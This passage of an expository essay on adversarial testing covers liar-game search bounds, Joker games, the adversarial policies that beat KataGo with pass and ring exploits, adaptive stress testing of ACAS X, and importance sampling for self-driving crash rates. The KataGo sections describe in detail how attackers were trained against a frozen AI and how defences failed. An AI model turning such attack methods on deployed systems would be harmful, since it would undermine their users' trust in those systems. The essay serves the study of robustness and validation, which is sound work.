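Sometimes the tester can supply the randomness herself. Suppose she and the program play rounds of Matching Pennies until their coins match, which is her goal. If she follows a fixed plan, an adversarial program can always show the opposite side. If she tosses her coin, she eventually wins with probability 1, because the program has to choose before the result is revealed. Randomizing doesn't help her with the drinks machine, which chooses its output after she has inserted her coin.

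### If the program sometimes cooperates

A third approach measures how much help the tester needs, without assuming anything about probabilities. *With a little help from your friends* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2023) introduces Joker games, in which the tester can play a joker at any point to choose the program's move as well as her own. She aims to reach the goal with as few jokers as possible.

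We find this number by working backwards from the goal. States from which the tester can force her goal need no jokers. Another state needs one joker if a single helpful answer could take her from it into this group, or if she can force her way from it to a state that needs one joker. We repeat this for two jokers, and so on. The drinks machine needs one joker, for when it chooses between tea and a refund. If the goal can be reached at all, a finite number of jokers is enough.

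A tester can't choose a real program's answer, so she makes her own half of the joker move and hopes for a helpful one. She may not reach the goal, but her strategy minimizes the number of helpful answers she needs in the worst case.

Van den Bos and Stoelinga tried such strategies on models of a network protocol, a drinks machine, an algorithm for choosing a leader among computers, and the file-storage service Dropbox. The models had 26 to 752 states. For each of 50 goal states, they ran 10,000 tests based on jokers and 10,000 that chose inputs at random. The joker tests reached every goal more often, and usually in fewer moves. Random testing never reached five of the drinks machine's goals, while the joker tests reached each of them more than 3,500 times.

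Random testing is a weak baseline, however. A comparison with Blass and colleagues' method would have been more informative, because the programs in this experiment were simulations that chose their outputs at random with equal probabilities, the situation that method was designed for. Counting jokers also ignores how likely each helpful answer is. A joker strategy would choose a route that needs one answer with a 1% chance over a route that needs two answers with a 50% chance each, although the second works 25% of the time.

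### When an answer may be false

In all these games, the tester can trust her results. If the machine serves cold water, that result is conclusive. But tests can also give wrong results. On the ladder, a jar might break at a safe level because of a hidden crack, or survive a fall that would normally break it.

Mathematicians have studied this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game, after Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each proposed a version. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number from 1 to a million and may lie once when answering the other player's yes-or-no questions. The problem is to find how many questions the second player needs to identify the number.

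A simple count gives a lower limit. Suppose there are n numbers and q questions. For any particular number, the answers can go in q + 1 ways: they may all be true, or any one of the q answers may be false. Each way produces a different series of answers, and no series can belong to two numbers, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. Since there are only 2^q possible series, q questions can be enough only if

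n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 16.8 million, so 24 questions are too few. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and the right side is about 33.6 million. Andrzej Pelc proved that 25 questions are enough. He also showed that the condition is exact for even n but slightly too weak for odd n. With three numbers, for example, four questions satisfy the condition, but the questioner needs five.

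*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy for finding one number among a million. Since a million is less than 2^20, each number can be written with 20 binary digits. The questioner first asks about each digit in turn. One number then fits all 20 answers, and 20 others fit all but one, so at most 21 candidates remain for the last five questions.

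She next asks whether the number is in a group made up of the leading candidate and about half of the others. If the answer is "no", either this answer is a lie and the leading candidate is right, or the lie came earlier and one of the candidates outside the group is right. Either way, no more lies are possible and at most 16 candidates remain, so four ordinary halving questions are enough. If the answer is "yes", she repeats the method with a smaller group. Asking each of the 20 questions twice, and a third time if the answers differ, could take 41 questions.

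As on the ladder, the player who answers does not have to choose a number in advance, as long as some number always fits all but one of the answers.

### What this implies for a noisy ladder

The counting limit applies to the ladder too, since each drop is a yes-or-no question. With plenty of jars and reliable results, seven tests are enough for 128 levels. If one result may be false, seven tests can cover at most 2^7/8 = 16 levels, and 128 levels would need at least 11 tests.

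Osthus and Watkinson's strategy doesn't carry over, because no single drop can show whether a particular binary digit of the highest safe rung is 1. A drop from level m tests only whether that rung is at least m. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, studied searches that use only such comparisons. Osthus and Watkinson say these results imply that 26 questions are enough for a million numbers, so the restriction to comparisons seems to add at most one question. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, proved that with E false answers, the method of Rivest and colleagues needs at most a constant multiple of (log n + E) comparisons.

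If the number of false answers can grow with the number of questions, success depends on the share of answers that are false. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, showed that a questioner who uses comparisons can always find the number if less than a third of the answers are false. If a third or more can be false, a hostile player can stop her whenever there are at least five possible numbers, however many questions she asks. By their formula, 163 drops are enough for a ladder with 1,000 levels if up to 10% of the results are false, provided the tester can use earlier results to choose each drop. If she has to choose all her drops in advance, even a very long list can handle only about six levels.

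These limits assume that a hostile player decides which results are false. If each result were instead independently wrong with probability 40%, the tester could drop jars from the same level many times and take the majority result. A hostile player with the same share of lies could save them for the drops that mattered most.

None of these results accounts for broken jars, and repeated drops can break many of them. With one jar and one possible false result, the tester can't be sure of the answer even on a ladder with a single rung above the ground. If the jar breaks on its first drop, that result may be false, and she has no jar left to check it.

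With two jars and enough drops, she can find the highest safe level on a ladder of any height. She climbs from the bottom and drops a jar from each level until she gets two survivals or two breaks. At most one result can be false, so two matching results settle whether the level is safe. If she sees one break and two survivals, the break was false, and she can trust every later result from her remaining jar. More generally, if up to E results may be false, she needs at least E + 1 jars, and that is enough if she can make as many drops as she likes.

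It also matters which answers can be false. Ellis and Yan study "half-lies", where the answering player may lie only when the true answer is "no". If the question is whether the jar breaks, this describes a jar weakened by earlier falls, which may break at a safe level but never survives at an unsafe one. The tester still needs a second jar, because a single break might be false. If only survivals can be false, she can trust every break, and one jar is enough if she drops it twice from each level before moving up.

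## What does a trained adversary find in a superhuman Go program?

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for anyone to test a trained player against every series of replies. A researcher can instead freeze the player, so that it stops learning, and train a second program solely to beat it. The second program serves as the refuter of the claim that no one can reliably beat the frozen player.

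In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a refuter against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They call the refuter an adversary and its way of playing an adversarial policy.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins. The program KataGo learned Go through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move it was already much stronger than the best human players.

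### Training against an opponent that stands still

In self-play, a trick stops working once the program learns to counter it. An adversary playing a frozen opponent can build its whole strategy around one trick, because the opponent never adapts.

Wang and colleagues kept most of the AlphaZero method but changed the search. In self-play, the program searches ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. For an adversary whose opponent plays quite differently, this would predict the wrong moves. So in the adversary's search, KataGo's own network chooses KataGo's moves. The researchers therefore need a copy of KataGo that they can run on any position, but they don't need to see its weights.

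The shortcut ignores KataGo's own look-ahead and so underestimates its strength, but it was usually good enough. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of these turns, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the number of simulations KataGo uses.

The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It started with random weights, so a strong KataGo would have beaten it almost every time. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early saved version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved to later versions and then let KataGo search more. They also trained the network to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end, so it could learn from games it lost.

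### A premature pass and a ring of stones

The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is a single V100 graphics chip running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by claiming one corner and leaving a few stones scattered over the rest of the board. KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones.

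Two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them, so some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. The flaw was easy to repair. After they added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

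The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, and the new adversary found a weakness that is much harder to fix. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. An amateur would capture the small group in the middle. For most of the game, KataGo typically forecasts a win with more than 99% probability, and the forecast often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

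This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of KataGo's training by the estimate at the time. It used 600 simulations per move, and more didn't help. Against KataGo without the passing rule, it scored as follows:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

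Search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the adversary when it ran ten million simulations per move. That much search takes more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

### Winning without being stronger

Amateurs easily beat this adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would make it by far the strongest of these players.

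Wang and colleagues were looking for a cycle like this, because a weak player that beats KataGo must be exploiting a particular flaw. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would have shown only that KataGo could be improved.

People can exploit the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the ring against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

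A match in July 2026 shows what it takes to beat KataGo by ordinary means. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a head start of two stones. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, the head start was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin used a long standard opening to settle much of the board early, then protected his lead. He lost the first game badly but won the decider by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). By contrast, someone who knows the adversary's trick can beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

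Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described the trick in August 2026 as playing dumb. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese report on his livestream, he says he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. The results against other programs make this plausible but don't prove it.

Players, many of them professionals, had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. The 97% is the rate at which one specialised opponent beat KataGo, and it doesn't measure how often KataGo goes wrong in normal games.

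### Training KataGo on the positions that beat it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was already forming. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against KataGo's updated networks. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against the May version at 4,096 simulations per move.

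Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested three defences. One was the developers' own training on constructed positions, which had gone on for longer by then. Another was repeated rounds of attack and defence, and the last was a different kind of neural network. New adversaries beat all of them:

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
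|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
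| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes any training an adversary inherited from earlier adversaries. It also uses a higher estimate of KataGo's own training, which lowers the original adversary's share from 14% to 10%.

The "gift" adversary, which exploits a flaw unrelated to rings, induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo would then need to capture one back. But the rule against recreating an earlier position forbids that capture, and meanwhile one of the adversary's dead groups has come back to life. This failure is odd because the input to KataGo's network marks every move that this rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

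In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift adversary and the latest ring adversary to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, after which it beat the May version with a larger ring.

### A different network

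KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns, and that this might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly.

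The program won two of three games against professionals, and its developers estimated that it played at top human level with 32,768 simulations per move. Even with twice as many simulations, it lost 78% of its games against a retrained ring adversary.

This is a slightly unfair test of robustness, since the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training and was weaker than KataGo. Its adversary had 2,632 GPU-days, although all but about 400 of these came from the original attack on KataGo. It is a more convincing test of the developer's explanation, because even the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 simulations.

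Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practises only against itself may learn a method of judging groups that works in the games it plays, but ring-shaped groups may be too rare in those games for training to correct the method.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues started the repeated rounds with an adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten, which had not been trained on rings. In each round, they froze the adversary and trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary.

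The side trained last usually won. Each new defender usually beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones, provided it used at least 16 simulations per move. The next adversary could then usually beat that defender and all the earlier ones. If the researchers had stopped after training the ninth defender, they would have had a program that beat every adversary it had played. They trained one more adversary, and it won 59% of its games against that program at 4,096 simulations per move.

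In the game about x + y = 4, the second player can choose her number to suit the first player's. The adversary has the same advantage against a frozen program, because the program's strategy is fixed and the adversary can look for a reply that works against it.

In Go, however, adapting last is not necessarily an advantage. White receives extra points that include a half point, so there are no draws, and the rule against repeating positions makes the game finite. By Zermelo's theorem, one colour therefore has a winning strategy. A program that had learned that strategy could win every game with that colour without further training, however long an adversary trained against it. The adversaries gained by adapting last because KataGo's play is far from perfect in some positions.

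The pattern had exceptions in rounds five, six and eight, when the adversary did badly against defenders that used 16 or more simulations. The ninth adversary later beat those three defenders too, so the earlier results did not show that KataGo was safe. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack.

The researchers also tested whether the ninth defender's weakness depended on facing an adversary trained alongside it. They trained another adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had discovered the ring attack, and this one also learned to attack a ring. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut the ring. KataGo blocks the cut and thereby fills its own last empty point, when capturing almost any of the exposed stones would have saved the ring.

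All nine adversaries from the rounds used rings as well. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the small group inside. A person who can beat one version can beat nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When the ninth defender played the original network, with 4,096 simulations on each side, the original won 66% of the games.

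### Did the attacks become too expensive?

The defences did make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues had noticed that attackers needed more computing power to raise their win rate against a KataGo with some training on rings, and they thought that much more of this training might make attacks impractical. The separately trained adversary's results partly support this. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, that adversary won only 4% of its games against the ninth defender at 4,096 simulations, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against an undefended KataGo.

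Defending against an attack that doesn't change also takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suggest letting the deployed program keep learning, so that it is no longer a fixed target.

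The amount of computing an attack now requires is difficult to measure. Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the smallest amount of computing that can train an adversary to beat it in a chosen share of games. Researchers can set an upper limit on this amount by training a successful adversary, but they can't infer a lower limit from a failed one, because somebody else might train a better adversary with less computing. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a version of the ring that worked against heavy search. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games against the ninth defender at 65,536 simulations, so a strong attack existed even though the separate adversary hadn't found it.

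The small percentages in the table exaggerate the attacker's advantage somewhat, because they are relative to all the computing that went into KataGo, most of which had nothing to do with defence. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, counting the adversaries needed to train the defenders. Training the separate adversary still took only about a fifth of that.

Later improvements to the network need the same kind of test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original adversary, which had no chance to adapt to their network. KataGo also adopted transformers in summer 2026. In its announcement *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promised fewer misreadings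 in complicated fights. Finding out whether rings still work against these networks would require training a new adversary.

Finding attacks with less computing would help the defenders too, since the search for attacks took up most of the computing in the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, describes a method called MADRID that doesn't require training an adversary. It searches for many different situations in which a program does badly, whereas a trained adversary tends to converge on a single trick.

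*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models trained to continue chess games move by move. One of its attackers picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise an illegal reply without finishing the game or knowing the best move, and a single one refutes the claim that the model always follows the rules.

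## How can an environment that plays to cause failures yield a failure rate?

People who test aircraft and self-driving cars need to know how often a system fails in ordinary use. The Go adversaries' win rates couldn't show this for KataGo. One failure proves that a system can fail, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the failure rate is below a required limit.

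In these fields, the tester plays the environment. She controls the other traffic, the wind or the sensor errors, and acts as the refuter of the claim that the system under test is safe. Without restrictions, she can nearly always win by causing a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane too late for us to avoid it.

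Worst-case reliability concerns whether anything the environment might do can make the system fail, while average-case reliability concerns how often it fails when the environment behaves as it usually does. Suppose one car fails on 1% of its trips, always in heavy rain at night, and another fails in a thousand situations, each of which comes up once in a billion trips. An adversary can make either car fail and has many more ways to do so with the second, even though the second fails on only one trip in a million in ordinary use.

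### What random tests can show

The simplest way to measure an average failure rate is to test the system in randomly chosen ordinary conditions. If it fails with probability p on each trip, independently of the other trips, the chance of no failures in N trips is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N. So after N trips without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 1,500 trips, that limit is about 1 in 500.

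American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). By the 3/N rule, a self-driving car would need about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it does better. Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would have a 78% chance of crashing at least once over that distance. Testers therefore have to allow for a few failures, which takes more tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how to calculate how many tests are needed when the true failure rate is about half the permitted one. For rarer events or more precise estimates, the distance can reach hundreds of millions of miles or more.

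An adversary finds failures much faster than ordinary trips do, but the 3/N rule doesn't apply to her tests, even if they are harder than ordinary trips. The rule comes from multiplying the same chance of success once per trip, which makes sense only if every trip is an independent draw from ordinary conditions. Suppose a car fails whenever low sun shines into its camera, which happens on one trip in a thousand. An adversary who only makes other cars cut in under cloudy skies could run 30,000 tests without a failure. The rule would then put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000.

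### Making unlikely disturbances expensive

Adaptive stress testing restrains the adversary by charging her for unlikely moves. Her moves are disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and a probability model says how likely each one is. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation at that step, she tries to maximise

p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)),

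subject to the simulation ending in a failure at step T. In other words, she looks for the most likely way for the system to fail.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward that a learning program can maximise:

- At each step before the end, the adversary receives log p(x_t | s_t), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the simulation ends in a failure, she receives a fixed bonus.
- If it ends without one, she loses points according to how far the system was from failing.

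Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In base-10 logarithms, she loses 3 points for one gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 4 points for four sensor errors with a probability of 1 in 10 each, so she prefers the gust if both cause a crash. The bonus is large enough that she looks for a failure first and then for a more likely one. She can see from the penalty for distance which unsuccessful attempts came closest to a failure.

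Lee and colleagues used this method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary chose the pilots' manoeuvres, except that the pilots obeyed each instruction after a delay of three or five seconds. ACAS X came as a finished program whose internal state the researchers couldn't see, so the adversary picked the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and could return to any point in an encounter by replaying the same seeds. It searched with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses.

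Two aircraft had a near-collision if they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary found one from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. When Lee and colleagues gave random simulation the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, it found none. In one near-collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots reacted, so a pilot told to climb began doing so from below the other aircraft. In several encounters with three aircraft, conflicting messages led the system to give all three the same climb rate, a known problem its developers were already addressing.

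The 18% is not a failure rate, because the adversary chose the manoeuvres and the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about once in 5,700. The other 82 searches do not show that those situations were safe, because the adversary may have missed a failure.

The designers needed to know how likely each failure was before deciding what to do about it. Some near-collisions happened because a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against this by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts during ordinary flights.

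Adaptive stress testing gives a probability density for each failure it finds. For the encounter in which the aircraft crossed in altitude, the density was 5.3 × 10^−18. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that people can easily misread such figures as evidence of exceptionally low risk. The density is for one exact sequence of disturbances and leaves out similar sequences that would also cause a failure. Any particular series of 50 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10^15, but anyone who tosses a coin 50 times gets one such series.

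Lee and colleagues also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. From 2,700 starting situations, the adversary found 10 where it could make ACAS X fail while TCAS succeeded, and 22 where it could do the reverse. Random simulations also favour ACAS X. But the counts depend partly on how easy each system's failures are to find, so they don't show how much safer ACAS X is.

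### Reweighting the failures

An adversary's tests can yield a failure rate if she chooses her moves at random with known probabilities. The tester can then correct for how often each scenario came up, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of the car on 1 trip in 1,000,000, and the adversary makes this happen in a tenth of her tests. The scenario is 100,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each crash in it counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. In 1,000 tests, the load falls about 100 times. If the car crashes in 20 of these, the raw crash rate is 2%. The reweighted total is 20/100,000 = 0.0002 crashes in 1,000 tests, or 1 crash in 5 million trips. This is correct because the load falls on one trip in a million and the car then crashes one time in five.

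For n tests, the general formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here x_i is everything the environment did in test i, and f(x_i) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. The natural probability of x_i is p(x_i), and its probability in the adversary's tests is q(x_i). The assurance company DNV recommends this correction in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, because without it the tester would mistake the failure rate in deliberately risky tests for the real one.

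A trip's weight is the product of p/q over all its moves. If another car would naturally brake sharply 1 time in 1,000 and the adversary makes it do so half the time, sharp braking multiplies the weight by 1/500, while driving on normally multiplies it by about 2.

In the example, the load didn't fall in the other 900 tests. If these were random ordinary trips and the car never crashed in them, they add zero to the estimated crash rate. But by the 3/N rule, 900 trips without a crash show only that the crash rate on ordinary trips is below about 1 in 300. The estimate of 1 in 5 million is therefore good evidence about crashes caused by falling loads, but very weak evidence about other crashes.

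### Failures the adversary misses

The estimate is correct on average only if the adversary has some chance of trying each situation that can naturally cause a failure. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car hits her half the time. This causes 25 times as many crashes as falling loads do. If the adversary never tries this situation, the estimate stays at 1 in 5 million, however many tests the adversary runs.

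A tiny chance of trying it is not much better. If the pedestrian steps out in one test in a million, each crash with the pedestrian counts as ten crashes. In 10,000 tests, the tester has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing such a crash. She will usually see none, and her estimate will be far too low. If she does see one, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimated rate, which is 200 times too much. These errors would cancel out over many repetitions of the experiment, but she probably runs it only once.

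*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies reweighting to harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage. The estimate can collapse even as the tests produce more failures, because the adversary may be causing the same few kinds repeatedly.

Lipkis and Agogino, of NASA, added reweighting to adaptive stress testing and tried it on a problem with a known answer. An aircraft drifts in gusty wind as it approaches a runway, and it fails if it lands too far to either side. The true probability of failure is about 4.02 in 10 trillion. The adversary learned which gusts were most likely to push the aircraft off course. Lipkis and Agogino then ran ten million landings, adding the adversary's gusts to the ordinary random wind in 95% of the steps. They used only the ordinary wind in the other 5%, which limited how large the weights could become.

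The estimate was 3.25 in 10 trillion, or 19% too low, with a standard error of 1.38 in 10 trillion. Random simulation would have needed about 2.5 trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure. But when the adversary had not finished learning, the estimates were consistently too low. Lipkis and Agogino therefore suggest also calculating an upper limit from random tests, even if these produce no failures. This limit doesn't depend on the adversary's skill, but it is very loose. Ten million random landings without a failure would give a limit of 3 in 10 million, almost a million times the estimate.

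Lipkis and Agogino replaced reweighting in a later paper, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), because the weights can vary enormously over long sequences of moves. The new method starts from a failure the adversary has found and makes a long series of random changes to it, favouring changes that make the disturbances more likely. To get a probability, it does this for many intermediate problems between ordinary conditions and certain failure. On a similar flying problem, it estimated a failure probability of 8.6 in a trillion, against a true value of 9.9 in a trillion. In both calculations the aircraft did nothing to correct its course, so a real autopilot would be a much harder test.

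### Adversarial cars

Feng and colleagues used reweighting to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes. In their simulation, the other cars choose manoeuvres with probabilities taken from recordings of real driving. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The remaining cars keep their usual probabilities.

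Most driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing about crashes, so Feng and colleagues trained it only on the critical moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps. They also deducted points for each crash in proportion to the crash's weights, instead of simply rewarding the network for causing crashes. The network therefore did best by making the likeliest crashes common in the tests.

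This reward fails if the network learns only from tests it has chosen. The network loses no points for a crash that never happens, so it can improve its score by avoiding crashes that would have large weights. When Feng and colleagues trained it this way, crashes became more frequent but the estimated crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that tried an adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

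The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Adversarial tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
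| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

For the 400-metre highway, they checked the estimate against 234 million ordinary simulated drives. The car crashed in about 1 adversarial test in 310 but only 1 ordinary drive in 6.3 million. After the adversarial results were reweighted, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes, so they are a reasonable check on the total rate but a weak one on the rates of particular types of crash. Both sets of tests used the same model of traffic, so their agreement doesn't show that the model matches real roads.

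The much larger speed-ups on the tracks need more caution. A real car drove among virtual ones, but Feng and colleagues used simpler traffic models there, because the full models would still have required about 10,000 laps. Nobody checked the result against ordinary driving, which would have taken 25 million laps. The car also received the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so the tests couldn't reveal a failure to see another vehicle. The adversary controlled only traffic, and the estimate leaves out crashes that depend on bad weather.

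### Getting the natural probabilities right

Reweighting can be no more accurate than the natural probabilities it uses. *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator that uses Feng and colleagues' training method, adjusts how often dangerous events occur so that its overall accident rate matches real statistics. Its claimed speed-up is 1,000 to 100,000 times. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) also matches the frequency of each type of crash, by adjusting how often simulated drivers make particular errors. The method assumes that the number of crashes an error causes rises in proportion to the error's frequency. This holds only for small changes, so the adjustment is made in several rounds.

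This makes the simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones, but a self-driving car may get into trouble in situations that human drivers handle easily. Crash statistics for human drivers are little help in estimating how common those situations are. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review of the field, criticises some researchers for reporting failure rates without any evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

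Another approach, subset simulation, divides a rare failure into stages. A tester might first estimate how often another car comes within ten metres, then how often such an encounter gets as close as five metres, and so on until the cars collide. If there are six stages and each has a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, the collision has a probability of 1 in a million, but the tester never has to estimate anything rarer than 1 in 10. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to outputs with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, which are still almost certain to appear once enough people use a model.

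A tester who wants to find faults to repair may do better with a different method from one who wants to estimate a failure rate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that methods designed for random samples can be ineffective at finding failures. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, covers both finding failures and estimating their probability.

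The natural probability of a failure can also change once people learn about it. Before anyone knew about the ring attack on KataGo, it was very unlikely to come up in an ordinary game, so a correctly reweighted estimate would have given it almost no weight. But a person who has learned the attack can use it in every game. Wind doesn't adapt to an aircraft's weaknesses, but where people can profit from a failure, its past frequency may be a poor guide to its future frequency.

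## Can language models examine one another by setting puzzles?

Testing a language model requires hard questions with known answers, and these have become expensive to obtain. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions from specialists, offered $500,000 in prizes for the best submissions. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), models write the questions for one another instead.

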